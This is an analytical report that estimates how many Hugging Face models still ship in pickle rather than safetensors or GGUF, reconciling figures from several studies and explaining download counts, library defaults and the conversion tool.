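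GGUF is the only format with a published whole-hub count from late 2026. Düzgün's scan on 26 November covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found GGUF files in 226,310 of them, or 6.9% (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). The files took up 2.56 petabytes, an average of about 11 gigabytes per repository with GGUF files.

Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF repositories in January 2026, 44% more than about ten months earlier. That is 5.9% of the hub's size at the end of February, which suggests that GGUF has grown somewhat faster than the hub as a whole. Just over 2,500 accounts owned these repositories, an average of about 60 each. A fairly small group of users who each upload many times more than the ordinary user can therefore noticeably shift a format's share.

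The GGUF count is almost no help in estimating how many repositories contain pickle, because the other 93% may contain pickle, safetensors, both or neither. Düzgün also extracted 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup, but a template can't be used to identify the format of a model's weights, because models in safetensors and PyTorch formats can both have one in a separate text file.

### How far the 2024 share still applies

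The count from July 2024 barely narrows down today's share. Assuming that every repository from that time still exists with the same formats, the 335,893 with PyTorch files would make up 10% of the hub in November 2026 if no newer repository contained pickle. If every newer repository contained it, the share would be about 90%. Neither extreme is right, because Qin and colleagues found thousands of pickle files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and many new repositories offer only safetensors or GGUF.

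In the snapshot by Erfan and colleagues, 1,778,163 of the 2,942,466 models, or 60%, dated from 2025 or 2026. The share of repositories that now contain pickle therefore depends mainly on how developers have saved their models since the 2024 count.

Only 97,940 of the models in the same snapshot, about 3%, had more than 100 downloads. A share that counts each repository once therefore mostly reflects models with few downloads, and the share of downloads in each format could be quite different.

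## How much pickle is there among the most downloaded models?

Kellas and colleagues found that, in March 2025, 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle-family file, and that these repositories received 80.5% of the group's downloads. But most of those downloads went to repositories that also had safetensors files, and Hugging Face's public counter does not show which copy of the weights people downloaded.

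### Ten measurements

Kellas and colleagues took ten measurements between January 2023 and March 2025 to find out whether people still used pickle models once safer formats were available. Each covered repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, a threshold they chose as a rough sign of real-world impact. The number of repositories that reached it rose every time, from 2,296 to 16,661. The last measurement covered only about 1.2% of the hub.

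The first seven measurements, from January to October 2023, come from two existing datasets. The team collected the other three through Hugging Face's API in August 2024, November 2024 and March 2025.

The team identified formats by file extension and checked only the latest version of each repository. Pickle files that an owner had deleted were therefore not counted, even though older versions of the repository may still be available. Some repositories had no model files, only instructions for loading a model through another library, and the team marked these as "missing files".

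### The mix in March 2025

The table gives the shares that Kellas and colleagues published for the last measurement. The final column is each group's share of downloads divided by its share of repositories, so 1.0 means that the group's downloads per repository match the average for all 16,661 repositories.

| Repository contains | Share of repositories | Share of downloads | Downloads per repository, relative to the average |
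|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any pickle | 44.9% | 80.5% | 1.8 |
| Pickle only | 26.6% | 19.1% | 0.7 |
| Pickle and safetensors | 18.3% | 61.4% | 3.4 |
| Safetensors only | 33.9% | 12.7% | 0.4 |
| GGUF | 17.3% | 5.0% | 0.3 |

The "any pickle" row is the sum of the two rows below it. If the other groups do not overlap, the remaining 3.9% of repositories had only other formats or no model files.

Repositories with both pickle and safetensors files make up less than a fifth of the group but receive three-fifths of its downloads. Many are probably older models whose owners added a safetensors copy and kept the pickle one for users of older software. Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, still has a pickle copy in a separate folder named `original`. In other repositories, the pickle file may hold no weights. Kellas and colleagues found versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that other developers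 had trained further and published with a pickle file of training settings. They do not report how many repositories with both formats use pickle only for such files.

A few models account for a large part of the downloads. To test their loading tool, Kellas and colleagues used 76 pickle models that work with sentence-transformers, a library that turns sentences into lists of numbers so programs can compare their meanings. In March 2025 these models had 204 million downloads, roughly a tenth of all downloads from repositories with pickle. If a few search systems changed how they load such models, the download shares could shift noticeably even if no developer changed a file format.

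Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were pickle-only, about the same proportion as in the whole group. Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel published over 500 of the popular pickle-only repositories, or at least a tenth of them.

### Figures that do not agree

The pickle-only share is 26.6% in the paper's chart but 21% in its text. The text also mentions 4,553 pickle-only repositories, from which the team drew a sample for a separate test of restricted loading. That is 27.3% of the 16,661 repositories, close to the chart's figure, whereas 21% would be about 3,500.

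The two percentages may reflect different definitions. In the chart, the pickle-only repositories and those with both pickle and safetensors add up to exactly the any-pickle total, so there is no separate category for repositories that have pickle and another format, such as TensorFlow, but no safetensors. If the chart counts these as pickle-only, the 21% could be the share that has no format but pickle. The paper does not confirm this, so about 27% is the better-supported figure, though some of the repositories it covers may also offer another format.

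The download totals also conflict with the chart. Kellas and colleagues report over 400 million monthly downloads for pickle-only repositories and 1.70 billion for repositories with both formats, which add up to the paper's figure of 2.1 billion for all repositories with pickle. Pickle-only repositories account for about 19% of downloads in these totals but 24% in the chart (19.1 out of 80.5).

The likely explanation is in the caption of the paper's trend graph. The text takes the 1.70 billion from the green line, which, according to the caption, covers every repository with at least one pickle model. Pickle-only repositories are therefore already in the 1.70 billion, and 400 million is 24% of that number, as the chart requires. The monthly downloads in March 2025 would then have been approximately:

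- 2.1 billion for all 16,661 repositories
- 1.7 billion for those with any pickle
- 1.3 billion for those with both pickle and safetensors
- 400 million for pickle-only repositories

On this reading, the paper counts pickle-only repositories twice in its total of 2.1 billion for repositories with pickle. Kellas and colleagues have published their survey data, so a recount could resolve both discrepancies.

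They also write that their 44.9% agrees with earlier estimates of 41% to 55%, citing Casey and colleagues for the lower figure and Zhao and colleagues for the higher. This agreement means little, because the 55% is a share of format entries, not repositories, and the 41% appears to be a mistake. In the count by Casey and colleagues, 41% is the share of files in safetensors.

### What Hugging Face counts as a download

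According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub measures downloads by counting requests for particular "query files". A repository can contain dozens of files, so counting every file request would count one user many times. Unless a library has its own rule, the query file is `config.json`, a small text file with the model's settings, or one of three similar files.

When a program loads a model from a repository that has both `pytorch_model.bin` and `model.safetensors`, it requests `config.json`, which adds one download, and then fetches one of the two weights files. The download count is the same whichever file it fetches. Repositories with both formats receive 61.4% of the downloads, so the share that involved pickled weights could be anywhere from about 19%, if every user of these repositories took safetensors, to about 80%, if every user took pickle. The true share is probably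 nearer the lower end, because widely used libraries now prefer safetensors when both are available.

Some libraries have different rules:

- For some libraries the query file can be `pytorch_model.bin` itself, and a download then does indicate a request for pickle.
- For NeMo, the NVIDIA toolkit, every file ending in `.nemo` counts.
- For diffusers, a library for image generation, the hub counts requests for an index file and for weights files in the repository's top folder. It ignores weights in subfolders, which the library fetches after the index.
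- Every GGUF file counts separately, because users normally need only one. Someone who copies a whole repository with ten GGUF files adds ten downloads.

Hugging Face can count a download even when no model is transferred, because it counts HEAD requests, which return only information about a file, as well as GET requests, which fetch the file itself. A program can send a HEAD request to check that its saved copy is still current.

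Download counts do not measure how many people use a model, because Hugging Face does not deduplicate model downloads by user, according to its *Publisher Analytics*. For datasets, the hub counts all the files that one IP address downloads from a dataset within five minutes as one download, according to *Datasets Download Stats*. An automated job that loads the same model every 40 minutes would alone generate more than 1,000 downloads a month. The models that meet the threshold Kellas and colleagues used may therefore include some with very few users.

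The threshold can also exclude models that people use. A repository that holds only `best.pt`, with no settings file and no library rule covering it, has no query file, so its download count stays at zero. The Hugging Face forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) includes reports from November 2025 and April 2026 of models stuck at zero, which one participant links to rules of this kind. Repositories with only a pickle file are among the most likely to lack a query file, so the study may undercount them.

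The download counter has had faults. The same thread began when a user noticed that the all-time total for one Qwen model had fallen from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days in June 2026, although a running total should never fall. A staff member replied that this was a known issue. Kellas and colleagues used monthly figures, which cover a moving 30-day window and can fall without any error, but the thread also mentions a 2025 bug that affected updates to both counts. These problems came to light after the study's last measurement and do not show that its data are wrong, but they are a reason not to read much into small changes.

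Hugging Face sells organizations a more detailed log of every download-related request for their own models, but outsiders cannot use it. The log includes the time, the type of request, an anonymized user and the software that made the request. Its listed columns do not include the file name, so even this log would not directly show whether a user downloaded the pickle or safetensors copy.

### Has the use of pickle increased?

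Kellas and colleagues conclude that monthly downloads of pickle models are increasing. *PICKLEFUZZER*, a later paper by Applegate and Kellas (2026), reports that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. Correcting for double counting lowers the final figure to about 1.7 billion, but the increase is still large.

In the trend graph, monthly downloads reach 1.7 billion for repositories with any pickle and just over 400 million for those with only pickle. Based on the shares in the table, safetensors-only repositories had about 270 million downloads a month by the end. The safetensors format was only four months old at the first measurement.

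The rise in the any-pickle line is weak evidence that people are loading more pickle files. When the owner of a pickle-only repository adds a safetensors copy and keeps the old file, the repository stays in the any-pickle group. If its downloads then triple, its contribution to the any-pickle line triples too, even if every user takes the safetensors copy.

Repositories with both formats contributed at least two-thirds of the growth in downloads. They had about 1.3 billion downloads a month at the end. Even if they had accounted for all 500 million monthly downloads at the start, they gained 800 million, while pickle-only repositories gained at most 400 million.

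Their real contribution was probably larger, because safetensors was so new in January 2023 that pickle-only repositories must have received a large part of the 500 million downloads. If pickle-only repositories received nearly all of them, their downloads later fell by about a fifth. But the 500 million may count pickle-only repositories twice, as the later total seems to. In that case, their downloads rose by 60% from around 250 million, much less than the roughly sevenfold rise for all repositories with pickle.

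The number of popular pickle-only repositories certainly grew. The 4,553 counted in March 2025 were almost twice as many as all the popular repositories, in any format, in the first measurement. But the total number of repositories above the fixed threshold of 1,000 downloads rose sevenfold as the hub and its traffic expanded. Pickle-only repositories made up about 27% of this larger group, very probably a smaller share than in early 2023, when safetensors had barely started to spread.

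At least 14,365 of the 16,661 repositories in the last measurement, or 86%, were not in the first. Because the ten measurements mostly compare different models, they cannot show how many developers switched format. Tracking the original 2,296 repositories across all ten dates would show this, if the older datasets recorded which files each repository held at the time.

The timing of the measurements makes the cause of any change harder to identify. There are none between October 2023 and August 2024, when Hugging Face's transformers library began saving models in safetensors by default and the study switched from existing datasets to its own collection. A jump between the two dates could come from the new default, the growth of the hub, or differences in how the datasets were put together. The three later measurements share a method but span only seven months.

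The hub has also more than doubled since the last measurement, so the March 2025 shares don't cover most of its current models, including the popular ones created since July 2025.

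## How has the mix changed since safetensors became the default?

Only 9.3% of the popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 contain a pickle-family file, according to Qin and colleagues. In older repositories, owners who adopted safetensors nearly always kept the old pickle file beside the new one. By contrast, Ohayon and colleagues write that users uploaded more pickle files than safetensors files over half a year, with more than 1.3 million against about 900,000.

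### When the defaults changed

Developers who don't choose a format save their models in their library's default, and for many models on the hub that library is Hugging Face's transformers. When EleutherAI announced the safetensors audit in 2023, it described a plan to change the transformers default in two steps. The library would first install safetensors for everyone, then start saving in it some months later. Without the delay, people with older installations would have been unable to open new models.

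Hugging Face's transformers library made safetensors a core dependency in version 4.30.0, released in mid-2023, according to *github huggingface/transformers v4.30.0*. From that version on, the library loaded `model.safetensors` instead of `pytorch_model.bin` when a repository had both.

A few months later, the default format for saving models changed too. Hugging Face merged the change, *Safetensors serialization by default*, on 31 October 2023 and released it in version 4.35.0. According to the release notes, Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.35.0*, every call to the library's `save_pretrained` function for a PyTorch model would now produce a safetensors file. Developers could still save in the old `.bin` format by setting `safe_serialization=False`.

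That option lasted a little over two years. Hugging Face's notes for a test version of transformers 5 list the removal of "non-safe serialization", and the final version 5.0.0 followed on 26 January 2026. alm0stsurely's blog post *The Breaking Change* (2026) describes the effect on LlamaFactory, a tool for training and exporting language models, whose export function still passed the old setting that version 5 no longer accepted. The removal applies only to saving through transformers 5, so developers can still call PyTorch's own save function or stay on version 4.

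Other libraries switched to safetensors at different times. In sentence-transformers, some components kept saving only `pytorch_model.bin` until a change published on GitHub made safetensors their default too. Hugging Face's huggingface_hub, a library for uploading and downloading files, has its own model class. In a GitHub discussion, a reviewer suggested switching that class to safetensors immediately, without first making it optional, because far fewer people used the class.

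None of these changes removed pickle from the training state. In January 2026, Hugging Face's *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution* tightened how the transformers Trainer loads the file that stores the state of its random-number generator. The Trainer read this file with `torch.load`, and on PyTorch versions before 2.6 a tampered file could run code. The fix did not change the file's format, so a model trained with up-to-date software can have safetensors weights and still come with pickle files.

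The new versions also changed how many files a model is split into. Version 4.35.0 lowered the default maximum size of a weights file, so large models were split into more files. Version 5.0.0 raised it from 5 to 50 gigabytes, according to Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 5.0.0*. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needed 28 safetensors files under the old limit and needs three under the new one. A count of files that spans January 2026 could therefore show safetensors declining relative to pickle even if developers kept saving the same models in the same formats.

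### Who governs safetensors

Hugging Face, which created safetensors, contributed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in March 2026, according to PyTorch. The Linux Foundation announced the move on 8 April in *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark, code repository and governance, while two Hugging Face maintainers still lead the daily work. Existing files and programs work as before, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

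The same post describes a plan that could affect the mix of formats much more than the change of owner. Hugging Face is working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself may save models in safetensors. PyTorch's save function produces most of the pickle files on the hub, and many developers call it directly or through libraries that Hugging Face does not maintain. The changes in transformers could not affect the files these developers save, but a new default in PyTorch would. The post gives no date for the change to PyTorch.

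Hugging Face also writes in the post that "tens of thousands of models" use safetensors. This is far below the 700,000 that Wu, Zhao and Wang reported in 2025, and Hugging Face does not explain where its figure comes from. The phrase seems too loose to use as a count.

### Popular models created since July 2025

The best evidence on new models comes from Qin and colleagues. They collected every Hugging Face repository that dated from between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026 and had more than 1,000 monthly downloads, which gave them 10,023 repositories. The 10,125 files in them that might have been pickle divide as follows:

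| Evidence for the file | Files | Counted as pickle |
|---|---:|---|
| Hub's pickle scan gives "safe" | 5,840 | yes |
| Hub's pickle scan gives "caution" | 2,998 | yes |
| Hub's pickle scan gives "unsafe" | 21 | yes |
| No valid scan result, own check finds pickle | 685 | yes |
| No valid scan result, own check finds no pickle | 580 | no |
| No valid scan result, file inaccessible | 1 | unknown |

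In total the team found 9,544 pickle files, in 929 repositories, or 9.3% of the 10,023.

The team's checks excluded 580 files without pickle and one inaccessible file, all of which would have counted if the team had relied on extensions alone. Even if each of these files was in a different repository with no real pickle file, the share would have been 15.1%, so the figure for this group would still have been low.

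Qin and colleagues write that 9.3% of the repositories "rely on Pickle", but they counted every repository with at least one pickle file. They do not report the share of popular new repositories whose weights come only as pickle, which cannot be above 9.3% and is probably lower.

The 929 repositories average just over ten pickle files each. Some may hold large models split into many parts, and others a series of checkpoints from one training run. The publishers include well-known companies. NVIDIA published the most downloaded file that the hub's scan labelled "caution", which has 1.5 million downloads a month. IBM published the most downloaded pickle file without a valid scan result, which has 2.6 million.

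At almost the same download threshold, 44.9% of repositories of all ages contained pickle in March 2025. The difference suggests that developers save new models very differently from older ones. It does not show how quickly their habits changed, because Qin and colleagues studied only one year's models. It also does not show how much of the change came from the new default in transformers. By July 2025, that default was 20 months old, GGUF had also become common, and developers may have been publishing different kinds of model.

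Version 5 of transformers removed the pickle option on 26 January 2026, midway through the study's twelve months. Comparing repositories created before and after that date could show whether the removal made any difference, but the published total covers the whole year. The effect was probably small, because developers using transformers already had to choose pickle explicitly.

The 9.3% covers only a small share of new repositories. Hugging Face grew from 1.86 million repositories in July 2025 to 2.67 million at the end of February 2026. The 10,023 repositories are little more than 1% of that increase, which excludes repositories added in the last four months of the study period. Models from June 2026 also had less time to reach 1,000 monthly downloads than models from July 2025.

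The download filter could also exclude some pickle models, because the hub's counter records no downloads for some repositories that hold only a `.pt` file. No one has measured how common these repositories are among new models, so the published pickle share is too low by an unknown amount.

### Over 1.3 million pickle files in half a year

The upload figures from Ohayon and colleagues seem inconsistent with a pickle share of 9.3%. If users uploaded 1.3 million pickle files and 900,000 safetensors files, pickle made up 59% of the combined total. The paper uses the figures to argue that pickle is "likely to remain a staple among users".

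The sentence with the figures has no citation, and the paper describes no method for obtaining them. The sentence before it cites studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Kellas and colleagues, but neither is a likely source, since both counted the files on the hub at particular dates rather than uploads over two quarters. Ohayon and colleagues may have counted the uploads themselves, but if so, readers can't tell whether they classified files by extension or counted a new version of an existing file as another upload.

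The same paper also puts the number of pickle-based models on Hugging Face at more than 1.5 million, citing the same two studies. The counts by Zhao and colleagues imply that at most 362,589 of the repositories they could open in July 2024 contained pickle. Elsewhere in the paper, Ohayon and colleagues give "over 1.5M" as the number of all model repositories on the hub. They may have mistaken this total for a count of pickle models, which is a reason for caution about the paper's figures.

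The paper does not date the two quarters either. Its introduction gives the hub's size as almost 2.2 million repositories, which the hub probably reached in autumn 2025. If so, the uploads date from about April to September 2025, and half of that period overlaps with the year that Qin and colleagues studied. A change over time is therefore unlikely to explain much of the contrast.

Whether a study counts files or repositories explains much of the difference. The 10,023 repositories studied by Qin and colleagues held 9,544 pickle files, or 0.95 per repository, even though nine in ten repositories held none. Hugging Face was growing by about 154,000 repositories every seven weeks in 2025, or about 570,000 in half a year. At 0.95 files each, these would have added about 540,000 pickle files, more than 40% of the number Ohayon and colleagues report.

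The calculation also works in reverse, from files to repositories. If repositories with pickle had an average of ten such files, as in the popular group, 1.3 million files would fit into about 127,000 repositories. That would be about 22% of the new ones, much less than 59%. But the result depends heavily on the average. With five files per repository, the share would be about 45%, and with fewer than 2.3, the files would not all fit into the new repositories. Uploads to older repositories make the estimate less certain still, because they add files without adding repositories.

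Side files can produce such a gap even when no model is pickled. In an invented group of ten repositories, all the weights are in safetensors. Nine of the repositories contain only one weights file. The tenth has four safetensors files, one for the finished model and one for each of three training checkpoints. It also has 13 pickle files: four copies of the training settings, plus three files per checkpoint for the state of the optimizer, the learning schedule and the random-number generator. The group therefore has 13 files in each format. Pickle makes up half of the files but appears in only 10% of the repositories, and a user who refused to load pickle could still use every model.

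Ohayon and colleagues conclude that users still choose pickle for its convenience, but this doesn't follow from the number of uploads. Some of those users may have chosen safetensors for the weights, and the Trainer added the pickle files.

Popularity probably matters as well, because the upload figures appear to cover the whole hub, not only popular models. In the popular repositories that Casey and colleagues downloaded in March 2024, pickle made up 48% of the pickle and safetensors files combined, when safetensors had been the default in transformers for less than five months. Pickle's share was 59% in the upload figures, which also count files and date from more than a year later. The higher share suggests that less popular repositories hold proportionally more pickle files, that repeated uploads inflate the later figure, or both.

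Many uploads could be repeats. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned an average of more than three versions of each repository. A developer who uploads a new checkpoint every hour may replace the same few files dozens of times, so if each replacement counted as an upload, a few automated training runs could account for many uploads in either format.

Differences in unit, popularity and side files are together large enough to explain why the two results differ, but the contribution of each can't be worked out without the data behind the 1.3 million. The count by Qin and colleagues is much better evidence for the share of new models that come with pickle, because they stated their selection rule and checked each doubtful file. The upload figures at most suggest that a great deal of pickle still arrives on the hub every month.

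### A study at 39 points in time

A study by Xiang (Shawn) Guo, a doctoral student at Victoria University of Wellington, may fill in the years between these measurements. Guo presented it in October 2026 at OpenSSF Community Day Europe, a meeting on open-source software security. According to the abstract (Guo, 2026), the study covers 10,000 Hugging Face models at 39 time points, 56,533 models in total, and 41 serialization formats. Only the abstract is public, and it contains no results.

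The design is still promising. If each time point has 10,000 models, the study has 390,000 observations of 56,533 different models, so the average model appears about seven times, and about 1,200 models would be new at each time point after the first. Guo could then separate two causes of change that most published counts combine: owners adding or removing formats in existing repositories, and new models pushing older ones out of the sample. If the time points are a month apart, they cover more than three years and could include the months around November 2023, for which Kellas and colleagues have no measurements.

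### The conversion tool and older models

A new default affects a model only when someone saves it again. For older models, Hugging Face offers an online tool that converts PyTorch weights to safetensors. Anyone can give it the address of a public repository. The tool makes a safetensors copy and sends the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can merge, close or ignore. Most evidence about the results comes from the 2025 study by Casey and colleagues.

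They collected 43,596 of the tool's requests, covering 35,094 repositories. The first dates from 7 November 2022. Owners had merged 13.9% of the requests, or about 6,100, and 83.5% were still open. The other 2.6% had presumably been closed without a merge. The hub had almost a million repositories by August 2024, so even if each merged request was for a different repository, the tool had brought safetensors to only about 0.6% of them. Nearly all the growth of the format must have come from developers who saved or uploaded safetensors files themselves.

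The paper takes the open requests as a sign that developers distrust the tool or do not want it, but neglect is at least as likely. Strangers can trigger a request, and the owner of a model from 2021 may no longer look at the repository. Owners who objected to the change could have closed the request, but very few did. By contrast, 93% of the requests from Hugging Face's own staff were merged, perhaps because the staff often had the right to approve changes in those repositories or knew the people who did.

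Owners merged 12.7% of the conversion requests opened in 2023 and 30.6% of those opened in 2024, even though the newer requests had had less time to be merged. The 2024 rate is probably based on few requests. The overall rate was 13.9%, so only about 7% of requests date from 2024 if the last weeks of 2022 had little effect on the total. People may also have stopped requesting conversions of models whose owners never reply, which would raise the rate without any owner becoming more willing to adopt safetensors.

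### What happened in 1,032 older repositories

Casey and colleagues also tracked how individual repositories changed over time. From a list of 996,939, they selected the 1,034 that existed before September 2022, had last changed in 2024, and held at least one model file. Two required permission to access, so the team studied the other 1,032, examining 4,889 commits (recorded changes) that affected model files. They downloaded each repository as it stood after each of these commits and identified the formats from the files' first bytes.

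Only 418 of these commits, about 9%, added safetensors files. The first three came six days after the format's release, in the GPT-2 and RoBERTa repositories. One person, who had also worked on safetensors, made all three to try out the format.

Of the 418 commits, 95.7% merged a request from the conversion tool. Few owners across the hub accepted the tool's requests, but almost all of the older repositories that gained safetensors did so this way. In the remaining commits, about 18, someone added safetensors by other means, and most of these came after November 2023. The timing fits the new default in transformers, since a developer who retrained an old model after that date would have produced a safetensors file by default. With so few commits, the timing could also be chance.

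Of the repositories that used the conversion tool, 394 (98.7%) still had their old PyTorch files afterward, and only about five had removed them. Conversion therefore increases the number of repositories with safetensors but hardly reduces the number with pickle.

The same result casts doubt on Casey and colleagues' conclusion that safetensors is replacing PyTorch's pickle-based format. They compared the formats in use at each repository's last commit of each year. PyTorch's format was the most common in every year from 2019 to 2024, although its share fell once safetensors files began to appear in 2023. Since nearly all the converted repositories kept both copies, most of this fall must come from added safetensors files, not from the removal of pickle files.

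### How the choice of repositories limits the result

The 1,032 repositories are unusual among older models because someone was still changing them in 2024. Most owners of old models may never return to them, and an abandoned repository can gain a safetensors copy only if someone accepts a request to add one. The adoption rate among all older models is therefore very likely lower than in this sample.

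The selection has a second effect. Merging a conversion request changes the repository, so a repository otherwise untouched since 2021 entered the study if its owner merged a request in 2024. A repository whose last change was a merge in 2023 was left out. The sample therefore favours repositories that converted in 2024 over those that converted earlier or never did.

On 27 March 2024 alone, the conversion tool accounted for 131 conversions in the sample, nearly a third of all the commits that added safetensors. A month earlier, the security company HiddenLayer had shown how an attacker could hijack the conversion service, which loaded the pickle file it was about to convert. Casey and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face had released a corrected version of the tool. That might explain why requests resumed, but it hardly explains why so many owners accepted them on the same day. A few organizations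 with many models, or one person with access to them, probably merged the requests in bulk.

About 399 of the 1,032 repositories, or 39%, used the tool successfully. If the 131 conversions took place in 131 different repositories that had no other change in 2024, excluding those repositories would lower the figure to 268 of 901, or 30%. Other merges in 2024 may also have raised the figure, so even 30% could be too high for older repositories that people actually maintain.

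The 98.7% figure is less vulnerable to this problem. It describes what owners did after accepting a conversion, and merging a request only adds a file, so the pickle copy stays unless the owner removes it. The share would probably be as high or higher among less active repositories.

### Why developers hesitated

To find out why requests stayed open, Casey and colleagues looked for those in which developers had discussed the change. Only 27 requests, fewer than one in a thousand, had at least two comments from people. The reasons below come from these 27, and the owners who never answered may have had other reasons, or none.

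Developers were mainly concerned about whether the converted model still worked. Some wanted to test the new file before merging it. Others reported that the tool had produced a corrupted file, the wrong files, or a model that performed worse. In one case, the converted file gave the output of the original model instead of the developer's fine-tuned version.

Tied weights, which are arrays that two parts of a model share, are one difficulty in converting models to safetensors. Safetensors handles them differently from PyTorch's format, so if a conversion records them incorrectly, part of the model may be missing its weights. In one discussion, Hugging Face's developers confirmed that the conversion tool compares the results of the old and new files. It did not compare the hidden states, the numbers that pass between a model's layers.

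The paper suggests that safetensors may itself damage some models, but the reports do not establish this, and the team did not reproduce the failures. Both formats can store exactly the same numbers, so a missing or misnamed array is a more likely cause of a changed result. Still, when Hugging Face changed the default, its release notes for version 4.35.0 asked users to report models that gave random results after loading and unexpected warnings about missing weights.

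Some developers found the security argument less persuasive than Hugging Face had hoped. When one asked what the point of safetensors was, a Hugging Face developer warned about what an attacker could do with a pickle file. Another participant offered the more practical reason that safetensors files load much faster in a popular image-generation program.

The team also studied 418 posts, code changes and discussions on Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. Many were ordinary questions about how to load or save a safetensors file. In one code change, a developer turned off safe saving because the model did not support it. These discussions show the difficulties of people who tried the format, since developers who had no trouble with it had little reason to write.

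Casey and colleagues recommend deleting the pickle file after a successful conversion, both for security and because the two copies can end up different. If an owner later updates `pytorch_model.bin` but forgets `model.safetensors`, people who load the same repository may get different models depending on their software. Since transformers has loaded safetensors files by default from version 4.30.0 on, most of its users would get the outdated copy.

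## Which kinds of model, and which other hubs, still ship pickle?

On Hugging Face, the best evidence of continued pickle use is for object detectors, speech models, text taggers and scikit-learn models. This evidence is mostly individual examples, because none of the scans of the hub breaks down its pickle count by task or library. Language models have largely moved to safetensors and GGUF, which in 2025 held over 90% of the hub's model data by size. For other hubs, the same studies give the number of models but not their formats.

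### Language models by size

In October 2022, about a month after the release of safetensors, language models were probably as dependent on pickle as any other kind. Su, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility*, downloaded 8,238 Hugging Face repositories from that month to study how well model files compress. Files ending in `.bin` made up 16.5% of the files but 71.9% of the storage. Language models accounted for 75.5% of the repositories, audio models for 5.2%, models that combine media such as text and images for 4.8%, and computer vision models for 2.4%. Most of the others had no category tag. The study does not split formats by category, but because about three-quarters of the repositories held language models, most of the `.bin` data must have been theirs.

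Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* that by 2025 safetensors and GGUF together held more than 90% of the model storage on Hugging Face, leaving less than 10% for all other formats, including pickle. The 2022 figure comes from a small part of the hub, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the change is far too large for the choice of repositories to explain it.

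Wang and colleagues found that other kinds of model take up only a tiny fraction of the storage space, so storage figures show almost nothing about which formats those models use. A language model with seven billion two-byte weights takes up 14 gigabytes, as much as 1,400 models of 10 megabytes each. Every small object detector on the hub could be a pickle file without noticeably changing the 90% figure.

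### Sixteen libraries that load pickle

The most useful guide to individual libraries is a list that Kellas and colleagues compiled to test their loading tool. They searched Hugging Face for popular pickle models whose pages included instructions for loading them with a particular library, reviewed the top 400 by hand, and accepted 16 libraries. They collected 252 models for these libraries, each with at least 100 downloads a month.

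The list cannot show how common pickle is in any library, because the team chose every model for having a pickle file. Some of the models probably have a safetensors copy too, and one sentence-transformers model has "safetensors" in its name.

| Library | Task | Models tested | Downloads, March 2025 | Functions and classes imported |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| sentence-transformers | comparing the meaning of sentences | 76 | 204 million | 5 |
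| huggingsound | speech recognition | 17 | 56.1 million | 3 |
| ultralytics (YOLO11) | object detection | 51 | 38.4 million | 63 |
| pyannote | working out who speaks when | 14 | 32.6 million | 18 |
| FlagEmbedding | text search | 14 | 11.1 million | 4 |
| flair | tagging names and parts of speech | 18 | 3.05 million | 34 |
| YOLOv5 | object detection | 12 | 24,800 | 28 |
| Nine others | various | 50 | 4.1 million | 3 to 4 each |

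The last column gives the number of different functions and classes that each library's pickle files import. A file that holds only named arrays needs very few: something to rebuild an array, a type for its numbers, and a table for the names. For twelve of the libraries, with 157 models between them, the files import at most five. PyTorch's restricted loader, which allows little besides arrays and basic types, accepts all of these files. Safetensors could store the same weights, so these libraries don't need pickle, and their models use it because of when or how someone saved them.

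The other 95 models belong to ultralytics, pyannote, flair and YOLOv5. Their files import between 18 and 63 functions and classes, and the restricted loader rejects all of these files. These models had about 74 million downloads in March 2025, compared with roughly 270 million for the other twelve libraries (the second figure is approximate because ten models appear under both sentence-transformers and FlagEmbedding). Most downloads on the list were therefore of models that could switch format without losing anything.

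A larger sample supports this. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, and in about 85% of them the restricted loader would accept every pickle file. In the other 15%, the most common unusual imports came from transformers and NumPy. Some of those files may only hold training settings.

A single publisher can account for much of a category. All 17 huggingsound models come from one account, jonatasgrosman, and recognise speech in languages including Arabic and Spanish. If that account replaced its pickle files, the pickle total would fall by 56 million monthly downloads.

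### Libraries that save whole objects

When a whole model is saved as one Python object, as YOLO detectors are, the file depends on the names of the library's classes. Kellas and colleagues found YOLO files that refer to one type of layer as `models.common.Conv`, although the installed library calls it `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. The shorter name works only in the folder where the original program ran. Safetensors would avoid this problem, but the library would then have to store a description of the model's structure separately and rebuild the model from it.

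The whole-object file is convenient for users who train a detector to recognise new kinds of object, because it saves their changes to the output layer along with the weights. Many people publish such adapted detectors. Qin and colleagues found that most of the 21 files labelled "unsafe" in their collection of popular new repositories were adapted ultralytics models. These files call `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object, and the team found nothing malicious in them. This is one of the few figures from 2025 or 2026 for a particular library, but it covers only files labelled "unsafe", so it does not show how many new YOLO models use pickle.

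The flair library's own loading function keeps whole-object files in use. Kellas and colleagues examined `ner-english-fast`, a flair model that finds names in English text and had over a million downloads. The loading instructions on its page use `SequenceTagger.load`, which turns off PyTorch's restricted loading because flair models need functions outside the approved list. Kellas and colleagues attribute such decisions by library maintainers to convenience and pressure from users.

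Some libraries, including flair, let developers attach training records that people who download the model don't need, such as data for the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the paths of output files. For 12 of the 18 flair models, the tool built by Kellas and colleagues left out objects of this kind, and the models still loaded and worked. Flair's developers could presumably remove these records before publishing a model, but the rest of the model would still be a Python object.

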